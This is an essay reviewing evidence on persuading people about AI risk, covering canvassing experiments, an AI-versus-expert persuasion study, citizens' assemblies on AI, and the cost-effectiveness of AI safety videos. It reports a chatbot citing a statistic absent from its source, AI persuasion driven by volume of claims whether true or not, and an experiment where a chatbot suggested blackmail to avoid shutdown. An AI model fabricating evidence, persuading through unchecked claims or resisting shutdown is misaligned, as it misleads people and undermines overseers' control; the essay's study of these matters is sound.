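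Samin reported 24 ratings, with a median of 5 and an average of 4.46, on a scale that he and a commenter treated as going up to 10. The rating question combined helpfulness with persuasion, though a reply can be helpful without changing anyone's mind. Some people who gave zeros were already convinced. Some AI safety researchers gave high ratings, which Samin found suspicious because they presumably didn't need convincing. He worried most that people who leave a rating may differ from those who close the page without leaving one.

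One critic tested the chatbot, and it gave a statistic that did not appear in the paper it cited, along with links that did not work. Samin replied that such errors were rare and that most conversations were about arguments, not surveys of scientists. Another commenter asked whether someone could build a similar chatbot to persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin said his chatbot worked because its arguments were valid, but he kept its instructions private in case someone altered them to argue for anything they wanted.

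A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the chatbot proposed a better measure. His group asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, both before and after they read an article or watch a video. The group counts a person as converted if AI appears or moves up the list, and by that standard it typically converts 30% to 65% of people. With this measure, people don't have to judge whether they were persuaded. But it can't show whether their beliefs changed or AI just came to mind more easily because they had read about it recently.

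Convincing people of the risk may also take different messages from winning their support for a remedy. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarizes an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants. Fear and a credible message did most to raise people's sense of the risk. Believing that regulation could work seemed to matter even more for their support of it.

### Stories at the door, by phone and by video

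Political scientists have tested doorstep conversations on other topics far more rigorously than anyone has tested them on AI. In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2019), Kalla and Broockman report three field experiments in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States. In this method, called deep canvassing, a canvasser arrives unannounced, asks for the voter's opinion on a policy and listens without judging it. The two then exchange stories about relevant experiences. In an earlier experiment on prejudice against transgender people, for example, canvassers asked voters about times when others had judged them for being different.

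In the first of the three experiments, on unauthorized immigrants, canvassers who used arguments alone had no detectable effect. When canvassers made the same arguments but also exchanged stories with voters, the voters' attitudes improved by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. That is enough to move someone from the middle of the range of opinion past about three people in every hundred. Kalla and Broockman think people resist arguments because giving in means admitting a mistake and feeling manipulated, whereas a story is harder to dispute and seems less like an attempt to control them.

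The other two experiments dealt with transgender people. Conversations at the door again had an effect of 0.08, and in one version canvassers used a video of someone else telling a story. Telephone conversations had an effect of 0.04. Half the effect at the door could depend on talking in person, but the door and phone experiments were separate and may have differed in other ways.

A later experiment, *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025), used video calls instead of doorstep visits. Trained canvassers talked with 1,485 Americans about unauthorized immigration for about ten minutes. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment. The story changed views, and the change lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people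 think better of the canvasser and consider the subject more carefully, but it added nothing to persuasion.

One commenter had told Samin that his chatbot should first ask people about their beliefs and listen, as therapists do in motivational interviewing. This experiment casts some doubt on that advice, because listening didn't make the same message work better. Listening may still help a campaigner learn what to say. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) likewise credits hearing about another person's experience with reducing prejudice.

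A canvasser can describe a friend who fears deportation, but no one has lived through an AI takeover, so it isn't obvious what the equivalent story about AI would be. She could talk about a cousin who lost his job to a chatbot, but the voter might then worry about jobs rather than a takeover. On the other hand, most people have thought about AI for much less time than about immigration. They may have less of a position to defend, so plain arguments could work better than they did in the first experiment.

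Canvassers are less persuasive when they ask for votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. The paper also reported nine new experiments, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold and again showed an average effect of zero. According to Mother Jones's account of the findings, advertising a few months before an election looked promising, but its effect had disappeared by Election Day.

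*What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, Kalla and Broockman's summary for campaigns, describes an exception. The organization Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls and intuition. The New York volunteer's guess of at least 15% per persuasive conversation looks high next to that figure. But Bores was running in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party and party loyalty can't settle the choice, so an average of zero in general elections doesn't show that the volunteer was wrong.

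### When an AI does the persuading

The most carefully controlled comparison of persuaders took place entirely in text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

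| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, in points, beyond the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

All 56 human debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

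The AI's main advantage was volume. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. This restriction cut the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. For both humans and AI, the more claims a persuader made, the more participants' views shifted, whether or not the claims were true. Participants were very poor at noticing inaccuracies.

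Several people had complained that Samin's chatbot answered a short question with a wall of text. Given these results, the length may be what persuades people, at least when they are paid to read the answers. The results also bear on the question about vaccines, because if false claims work about as well as true ones, somebody could build an equally persuasive chatbot for a false belief. In that case, Samin had good reason to keep his instructions private.

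In the fourth experiment, canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, tried to get participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. However, the sums were tiny, and the canvassers had to type, so they couldn't use any skill they had at reading faces or filling silences.

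Hackenburg and colleagues also asked the human persuaders how they had approached each conversation. In 71% of cases, they said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. This seems to conflict with the immigration experiment, in which arguments had no effect until canvassers added stories. One possible explanation is that debaters and crowd workers who choose their own approach tell stories badly. The experiments also differ in topic and in whether the listener had signed up for a conversation or had opened the door to a stranger.

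### Presence, interaction and who takes part

None of these experiments presented the same case about AI risk both in person and online and compared the results. The argument that in-person talk has special power therefore rests on indirect evidence, which doesn't much favour physical presence. Stories worked over the phone and on video calls. Typed messages from an AI changed people's views more, at least at first, than deep canvassing did (0.08 standard deviations). Hackenburg and colleagues accept that their human experts might have done better face to face, where rapport and standing could matter more, but they also cite earlier research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

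Meeting in person could still matter because of trust. These experiments don't rule that out, because every persuader was a stranger. But friends trust each other online too, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between friends can be unusually effective. If trust is what makes the difference, comparing friends with strangers is more useful than comparing in-person with online discussion.

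Interaction is a more plausible explanation, perhaps because someone can answer people's objections. In the first round of the AI Impacts poll, each argument appeared with counterarguments below it, without replies. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate of the risk and seven raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, the balance tipped toward higher estimates. The Harvard audience also heard objections, but Soares was there to answer them, and his listeners' estimates rose. The two audiences were very different, so this comparison is only weak evidence. A commenter on the poll suggested printing a reply under each counterargument, which would test whether people need a live exchange or just an answer.

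Interaction is clearly not enough by itself. The arguments-only canvassers were having live conversations, and they changed nothing.

Much of the apparent difference between channels may come from who agrees to take part. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Hackenburg and colleagues measured acceptance among participants paid about £12 an hour, and they say a 14-minute political exchange would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

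Differences in participation can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose a campaign sends 1,000 people a link to a chatbot, and 20 of them talk to it long enough to shift by 13 points. The average shift among the 1,000 is 0.26 points. If a canvasser knocks on 1,000 doors and 300 people talk to her and shift by two points, the average is 0.6. These participation rates are invented, but every result in this area needs some such adjustment. The Harvard audience had given up an evening, and the New York voters had stopped on the street. Door-to-door canvassing also reaches a selected group. In *101 humans of New York on the risks of AI*, the canvasser deliberately went to poorer neighbourhoods but still expected to be hearing from the wealthier residents of each one.

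An experimenter can get around the problem by inviting people at random and surveying everyone invited, including those who ignored the invitation. For AI risk, that would mean drawing names from a voter list, inviting some people to a local talk, sending others a link to a recording or a chatbot, and leaving a third group alone.

### How much is left months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants. Of those who had discussed a policy, 2,782 rated it again, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans'. Participants in the charity experiment got a new £1 to divide about four and a half months after the first, and neither the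 AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

Deep canvassing has a smaller initial effect, but it seems to fade less. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 25, then 0.08 standard deviations is two points, roughly what remained of the AI's effect after ten months. This conversion is crude, and the subjects and waiting times differ. Still, it suggests that a study can't rank channels by measuring opinion only on the day of the encounter, since effects of 13 points and two points may end up about the same size.

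All the AI risk figures above were measured on the day of the encounter. If the Harvard audience kept between 5% and 14% of its change, the rise of 6.4 points would have shrunk to less than one point by the following winter. The audience's answers before the talk also give some reason to doubt that the effect lasts. People who had already heard a great deal about the arguments gave estimates no higher than those of people who had heard a little. If each exposure left a lasting increase, the first group should have started higher. This comparison is weak, however, because newcomers who choose to attend a lecture with that title may already be unusually worried.

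It matters less that a change of view fades if the person has already acted on it. The charity kept the money participants gave on the day, although the persuasion had worn off by the autumn. An audience member who joins a local group on her way out may also hear the arguments again every month, though nobody has tested whether repeated conversations about AI make a change of view last. Campaigners who want a listener to act therefore have reason to ask her before she leaves.

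Kestin and Soares can't follow up on their audience's views because the survey was anonymous. At the next event, organizers could ask for email addresses and send the same questions two months later. They could also compare an hour-long talk with events where citizens study AI for several days, which give people more time to form a view they will keep.

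## What citizens conclude when they deliberate about AI

A minipublic is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who spend several days learning about an issue and discussing it. Its organizers try to be neutral, unlike a canvasser or public speaker who is campaigning. But minipublics show how people's views of AI change after a much longer discussion than a canvasser has at the doorstep. Some meet in person and others online.

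### The case for asking a few people to study

A voter who spends twenty evenings reading about AI regulation still has only one vote among millions, so she may reasonably decide not to bother. Political scientists call this rational ignorance. As a result, polls often record opinions that people have given little thought, and the people who speak up at public meetings may not be representative of the public. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy et al., 2025) argues that a minipublic is meant to solve both problems. Random selection makes the group resemble the public, and the organizers provide time, information and opposing arguments. The group's conclusions are meant to show what the whole public would think if everyone could study the issue under the same conditions.

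Public deliberation takes two main forms. A deliberative poll surveys hundreds of people before and after they deliberate, while a citizens' assembly is usually smaller and writes recommendations. Advocates claim that these groups make a decision more legitimate, because a government can point to the considered judgment of ordinary people. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 deliberative processes worldwide.

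The philosopher Cristina Lafont has raised a concern about the people left out of deliberation. Members who change their minds no longer agree with the public they are supposed to represent, which hasn't heard the arguments that changed them. If deliberation doesn't change their minds, an ordinary poll would have given the same answer for less money.

Fishkin and colleagues offer three replies. The first is that the result still shows what the public would think if it were better informed, though that gives someone at home little reason to accept the result. The second is to publicize the members' reasons, which is a form of broadcast. The third and most ambitious is to have the public itself deliberate in the same way, which is why they are interested in software that can run discussions without human moderators.

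### Four days at EPFL

In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, worked with the University of Geneva to hold a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the assembly worked.

The organizers mailed a link to a short questionnaire to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses supplied by Switzerland's statistical office. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and able to attend all four days. The organizers set targets for age, sex, education and political position, then chose 40 people by a lottery weighted toward volunteers from under-represented groups. When someone declined, they drew a replacement.

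On the first day, members agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, and met two members of parliament. On the second day, they questioned experts, discussed their hopes and worries in small groups, and voted on which issues mattered most. Two weeks later, they reduced eight groups of issues to five and assigned each to a small working group. On the last day, the working groups drafted proposals and brought them to the whole assembly, which debated them and settled some disagreements by vote. Facilitators edited the text on a large screen so everyone could check it.

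The assembly adopted 20 proposals, by the organizers' count. Members wanted a federal office for AI, a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, an independent body to audit AI and a task force on cybercrime. The 39 members who answered an exit survey reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than they had held at the start.

The lottery only partly corrected for who volunteered. People on the political right made up 11.2% of those who answered the questionnaire, 6.8% of the volunteers and 8.1% of the final group. The organizers also didn't balance the group by attitude to AI, although the questionnaire asked about it. People who dislike AI or find it dull may be less willing to give up two weekends to discuss it. Even a random group of 40 can easily differ from the public by 15 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so an assembly of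 this size is better suited to writing proposals than to measuring opinion.

The organizer may also have influenced the result. The EPFL AI Center hosted the assembly and helped pay for it, and one of its researchers gave the introduction. The members then called for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL first among their examples. They might have done so anyway, since 57% of the questionnaire's respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they couldn't easily have noticed if the speakers had left out a topic.

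### What panels have concluded about AI

Several other panels have met online, some of them sponsored by technology companies.

| Exercise | Organizers or sponsors | Participants | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Community Forum, October 2023 | Meta, Stanford and the Behavioural Insights Team | 1,545 in four countries | One weekend by video | How chatbots should treat users |
| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, October 2023 | Syracuse University and the Center for New Democratic Processes | 40 | Eight days by video | AI that uses health records, faces, browsing histories and administrative data |
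| Meta Community Forum, October 2024 | Meta and Stanford | About 1,000 in five countries | Deliberative forum | Personalized and humanlike AI agents |
| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | EPFL and the University of Geneva | 40 | Four days in person | AI in general |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | Stanford with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft | 503 in two countries | Online | What AI agents may do for users |

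The 2023 Meta forum has the most detailed figures. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants read arguments for and against 38 proposals, discussed them in small groups and put questions to panels of experts. They answered the same survey questions before and after.

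| | AI has a positive impact: before | After | Has used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% | 62.0% | 74.3% |
| Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 69.0% |
| Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% | 64.2% | 73.6% |
| United States | 49.8% | 54.4% | 59.5% | 71.3% |

Participants remained critical of chatbots. In Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points. People who had used chatbots and people who hadn't also moved closer together in their views of the proposals.

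In *Navigating the Future of AI*, a summary from Stanford CDDRL, the centre that houses the project, Alice Siu, one of the organizers, attributed the more positive views to informed discussion. But using a helpful chatbot could also improve someone's opinion of AI without any discussion, and between 7% and 12% of participants in the table seem to have tried one for the first time between the two surveys. The researchers could check this by looking separately at people who had already used a chatbot before the first survey.

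Uneven participation makes the result harder to interpret. Only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of a comparison group, who only had to answer a second survey, did the survey. People who spent a weekend discussing chatbots were probably more interested in them than people who only answered the survey. Here too, a stricter test would survey everyone invited, including those who didn't take part.

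Meta's choice of questions also limited what participants could conclude. Meta asked whether chatbots should seem human, remember past conversations or take part in romantic relationships, but not whether companies should build more powerful systems at all.

The US assembly's conclusions about responsibility might appeal less to companies. Zhang (2024) reports in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that most members wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to determine who is accountable when AI causes harm. They also agreed that a system that violates people's civil rights does serious harm even if it is "technically correct". Zhang, who organized the assembly, recommends public funding for such projects to keep them independent of corporate interests.

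The later company forums returned to product design. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants in 2024 supported agents that remember conversations and respond to emotional cues, especially if users stay in control. Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants in 2025 favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but became more open to those uses if a person had to approve the final action.

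vTaiwan, a public consultation project in Taiwan, asked participants more directly about regulation at a workshop in December 2024. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) compares their answers before and after discussion. Only 30% changed their answer on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry, which the paper interprets as a sign of entrenched views.

These results seem at odds with the Harvard book event, where Kestin and Soares found that listeners became more worried. But the Harvard audience heard an hour about extinction, while the Meta participants spent a weekend discussing how chatbots should behave. Campaigners can't assume that more discussion of AI will increase worry about extinction, because the effect depends on what people discuss.

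### The question few panels have asked

Few minipublics have considered extinction or superintelligence, and none in the table had either as its assigned subject. The other projects on Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* page cover topics such as AI agents and using AI to make information more reliable.

The Swiss assembly's members chose their own issues, so they could have taken up the question of losing control of AI. In the questionnaire beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% who were that concerned about job losses. The assembly made jobs one of its five issues, but none of its proposals dealt specifically with losing control of advanced AI. The closest passage is in the preamble, where the assembly calls AI a "good servant,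 bad master" and asks for limits on its power to make decisions by itself.

The members may have considered the danger and decided that other problems were more urgent. They may also have found it easier to write a proposal about retraining workers than one about controlling a system that doesn't exist yet. Or the experts may have said little about the danger. The report's summary of the main presentation mentions AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects, but not loss of control.

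Members of Project Save the World, a peace organization, discussed superintelligence in a five-week inquiry in late 2025, described in Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The participants volunteered and promised to study at home. The organizers acknowledged that they had not been able to choose people by lot, and the final recommendations call for a global citizens' assembly chosen that way. People who join such an organization are likely to take threats to the world seriously, so their conclusions are weak evidence of what a random group would decide.

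Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that an assembly is well placed to decide what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and later to review whether institutions acted properly. It is badly placed to diagnose a technical failure, which takes specialist knowledge and speed. Officials have to act quickly in an emergency, but an assembly could set limits on their powers in advance.

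Organizers could use this distinction to put extinction risk to a panel. Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and 40 citizens can't settle that in four days. But they could say what they would want governments to do if the chance were one in ten thousand, one in a hundred or one in ten, and what benefits they would give up to lower it. A government could then use the panel's answer for whichever estimate it found most credible. The answers might be unreliable, since people find small probabilities hard to think about and may reason differently about a policy for humanity than about a risk to their own families.

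Briefing the members would be harder still. If an expert who puts the risk near zero gets as much time as one who puts it at 70%, members may wrongly conclude that researchers are evenly split between the two. Organizers could choose members for several panels by the same lottery, give each panel different speakers, and compare the conclusions. If most panels ended up worried after hearing good arguments on both sides, campaigners would have much better evidence than a lecture audience can provide. Worry that appeared only when the speakers were mostly on one side would be a reason to doubt the arguments, or at least how campaigners present them.

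### In a room or by video

The Swiss assembly met in person and the US one met by video, but they differed in so many other ways that their results can't show which format works better. To compare the formats fairly, researchers would choose one group by lot, randomly assign half to meet in person and half by video, and give both halves the same briefing and speakers.

The formats do differ in who can attend. The EPFL AI Center says meeting in person for four full days limited how representative its assembly could be. Zhang thinks video makes assemblies cheaper and more accessible to people who can't travel. Some online systems take less time. On Polis, which vTaiwan used, people write short statements and vote on one another's. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, say such systems are cheaper to expand but typically lack some of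 the depth and humanizing benefits of talking face to face. They see these systems as a complement to assemblies.

A live video discussion keeps more of the exchange, but it usually needs a moderator. The Stanford platform that hosted the 2023 Meta forum automates moderation. It puts speakers in a queue, prompts people who haven't spoken, and intervenes when someone is uncivil. It also asks the group to vote on whether it has discussed a proposal enough to move on. According to Fishkin and colleagues, each turn is limited to 45 seconds. In the earlier experiment on group size, students in groups of ten ended up with opinions closest to those of whoever talked most, and a limit on the length of turns might weaken that effect.

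It also keeps contributions short. If a weekend includes eight hours of small-group discussion, 38 proposals get less than 13 minutes each. That allows about 17 turns, or fewer than two per person in a group of ten. Each person has enough time to state a view and perhaps answer one objection.

Fishkin and colleagues report that participants rated the platform at least as highly as they had rated human moderators in other projects. Their experiment, on climate change, involved nearly 1,000 people in 104 online groups and nearly 700 others who only answered the surveys. This design can show the effect of online deliberation compared with none, but not whether the same people would have changed their views more in person.

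Automation is attractive because it could let many more people deliberate. Even 1% of American adults is about 2.6 million people, or 260,000 groups of ten, and few organizers could find that many trained moderators. But Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation properly.

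Other software tries to improve the discussion itself. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants worked through their views with an AI before meeting their group. Their opinions moved in the same overall direction as other participants', but the most extreme members of each group ended up closer together. In *Beyond Moderation*, an AI drafted possible points of agreement, had participants vote on them and suggested what to discuss next. Participants preferred these conversations, and this preference was strongest among people who had started with extreme views.

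However, agreement isn't always an improvement. If one member of a group has a well-founded fear that the others find strange, a tool that steers the group towards common ground may leave that fear out of the conclusions.

Automated moderation would also skew who takes part in a panel on AI risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports an experiment in which telling people that a deliberation would use AI made them less willing to take part and led them to expect lower quality. People who saw AI as risky reacted more negatively. Losing them would be one source of bias among many for a panel on housing, but it would leave a panel on AI risk less worried about AI than the public is. Balancing the group by age and education wouldn't fix that. Human moderators avoid the problem, whether in a room or on a video call.

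### What sponsors did with the advice

Ireland shows that a minipublic can lead to constitutional change when a government is ready to act on its advice. In 2013 the Convention on the Constitution, made up of 66 citizens chosen at random, 33 politicians and a chair, recommended allowing same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a 2015 referendum. An assembly of 99 citizens later recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the proposal, and 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban in 2018.

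The Irish parliament had set the questions, and the government had promised to respond to each of the Convention's recommendations within four months. Because Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, people who had not taken part also got to decide, which partly answers Lafont. Voters approved same-sex marriage, but on the same day 73% of them rejected a lower minimum age for presidents, which the Convention had also recommended. Irish opinion on marriage and abortion had been changing for years, so the assemblies may have done more to show politicians that a vote was safe than to change the public's mind.

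The AI panels had weaker links to anyone with the power to act. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), Meta described its 2023 forum as a complement to the advice it gets from experts and others. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies, a publication on digital participation, that "the commitment is very real". After the 2024 forum, the company promised to publish more about how it was using the results, and Stanford planned calls to update past participants. But Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists what participants wanted without naming a product or policy that changed as a result. Even if Meta introduced an approval step for risky actions, it might already have planned to do so. Publishing its plans before a forum would let outsiders see whether the participants had made a difference.

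The US assembly's organizers planned to influence policy through a public report. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Zhang said the report would describe how members wanted the government to approach AI risk. The EPFL AI Center calls its assembly's proposals a working basis for academic and political debate and says it will look for ways to bring them into that debate. Neither description includes a promise from a government to reply.

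Several proposals aim to connect public deliberation to AI governance. A report summarized by the Social Science Research Council (SSRC) proposes that bodies that govern AI create "docking points" where they would have to hear evidence from public deliberations. In the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, researchers recommend a permanent UK assembly on AI. An article in Fortune (2023) suggests a global assembly working alongside local ones. It cites a European Union conference in 2021–22 that combined four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens with events that drew 700,000 people. A similar format would at least reach far more of the public than a single panel does.

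An advocate who wants a panel to influence a law could ask a minister or committee, before invitations go out, to promise a public reply. OpenAI accepted a limited version of this in 2023, when 1,000 Americans ranked AI risks online. It agreed to consider the results, but not to follow them. The Collective Intelligence Project's report on the exercise, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, calls OpenAI a "committed audience" and includes its response.

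## What an hour or a dollar buys in each channel

In a citizens' assembly, a few dozen people spend several days on a subject, while a video may reach millions of people for a few minutes each. A campaigner who can pay for only one needs to know how each would change opinion and what it would cost. Most published figures on AI risk measure how much attention a dollar buys, which is easier to measure than a change in opinion.

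### Minutes watched per dollar

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, ranked channels that explain AI risk on YouTube and TikTok. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute, which they calculate as

views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment.

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. When creators did not send their own data, Abramovitch assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video. The other three terms are judgments.

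Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population. It is higher for viewers who have more money or influence, or who are choosing a career, and it could reach a billion for a video watched only by the president of the United States. Fidelity is how well a video conveys its message compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. A video has a fidelity of 0.25 if a rater would trade four minutes of it for one minute of a Miles video. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the rater most wants people to hear. A rater who mainly wants viewers to take jobs in AI safety might give 0.5 to a call for a pause and −1 to a call to build AI as fast as possible.

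Abramovitch estimated that Miles's own channel had 31.6 million viewer minutes and cost $1 million ($100,000 a year for ten years), or 31.6 minutes per dollar. Miles scored 12 for audience and 1 each for fidelity and alignment, which gives 31.6 × 12, or about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good channels get roughly 150 to 300 minutes of viewing per dollar, while a TikTok channel at the bottom of their table gets 18. For comparison, they estimate that paying people the average world wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and that a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 24, after tripling its score because it reaches mainly Americans.

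Miles then supplied better data. People had watched his channel for 46.4 million minutes, and he estimated another 97 million for his appearances on Computerphile, a computer science channel. He had also received only about $300,000. These figures raise his score from 379 to about 5,700. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the pay Miles gave up to make videos. That is a sensible way to count cost, but the difference in cost explains only about a threefold increase in the score, and the rest comes from the watch time. Neither score measures what another dollar would buy, which Abramovitch agreed was the more useful figure.

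Michaël Trazzi, who ran the TikTok channel that scored 18, objected that the table had his viewing time wrong by a factor of ten. He also disputed his quality score of 0.1. After a commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take much in, he halved his fidelity score and calculated a quality score of 1.0. Abramovitch answered that the weights were subjective and that readers should enter their own.

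Abramovitch based his weight for Miles's audience partly on asking about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. But Abramovitch had met nearly all of them at two San Francisco venues popular with people interested in AI safety, so his sample could show which videos had helped bring people into that circle, but left out viewers whom the same videos had bored or put off.

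Another commenter, Michael Dickens, argued that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first. When he ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, while Miles had 7. Abramovitch asked in reply when anyone had ever acted because of a video shorter than a minute. Advertisers also seem to value short videos less. Drew Spartz, who makes long videos about AI risk, said creators earn 10 to 100 times less per view from short videos than from long ones. But advertisers care about sales, and a short clip might be enough to make someone aware of AI risk for the first time.

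One commenter said that counting viewer minutes is like counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Abramovitch agreed that he ultimately wanted to buy things like career changes, protests and letters to governments, but defended minutes as a proxy for them.

Trazzi responded in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) that a funder who wants action should count actions. He gave the example of a video in which Siliconversations, a small channel, urged viewers throughout to email their representatives with ControlAI's online tool. It produced more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. He believed, from talking to people involved, that a more polished video with 1.4 million views had produced far fewer emails. Trazzi admitted that counting emails is short-sighted too, since a video can also be the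 first step in a career change that takes years.

### Two expensive videos

In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, started a YouTube channel called AI in Context. Its first long video retold *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The second covered how Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, came to call itself "MechaHitler".

| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
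|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The first video got more than 500 minutes of viewing per dollar, before any adjustment for quality. The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views.

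Staff at 80,000 Hours guessed that an hour of watching their videos was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organization's website. They valued watching less because viewers pay less attention and are less likely to be the people the organization most wants to reach, though viewers are also less likely to have found it without the video. At the bottom of that range, the equivalent of one hour of reading cost $33 with the first video and $117 with the second. The staff considered even those costs reasonable compared with their other programmes. But they had little information about who was watching or whether anyone behaved differently afterwards, and they had not decided what they wanted viewers to do.

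Links from outside YouTube brought in 4% of the first video's traffic and 1.1% of the second's. YouTube therefore supplied nearly all the audience, which fits the evidence from Twitter that most very popular videos spread by broadcast. Hank Green, one of the best-known science presenters on YouTube, told his followers to watch the second video twice, but the team saw no clear effect on its views.

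### Paying people who already have an audience

A campaign can also pay established creators. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of Green's programme SciShow got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. Without the fee for each video, nobody can compare these deals with the cost of making a video from scratch.

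Paid creators can reach people who would never look for a channel about AI safety. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, required its creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. One of them, Janet Oganah, has a TikTok audience that is about 70% women, many of them in East Africa or the African diaspora, so her viewers are probably hearing about AI risk for the first time. But she posts mainly about AI and jobs. Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". In Abramovitch and Chen's terms, a sponsor may be giving up some alignment to get a larger audience.

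The size of a video's audience can have little to do with its content. Spartz gave the example of a video he made about an experiment at Anthropic in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the company's research paper. The same video then got 10 million views, which multiplied its minutes per dollar.

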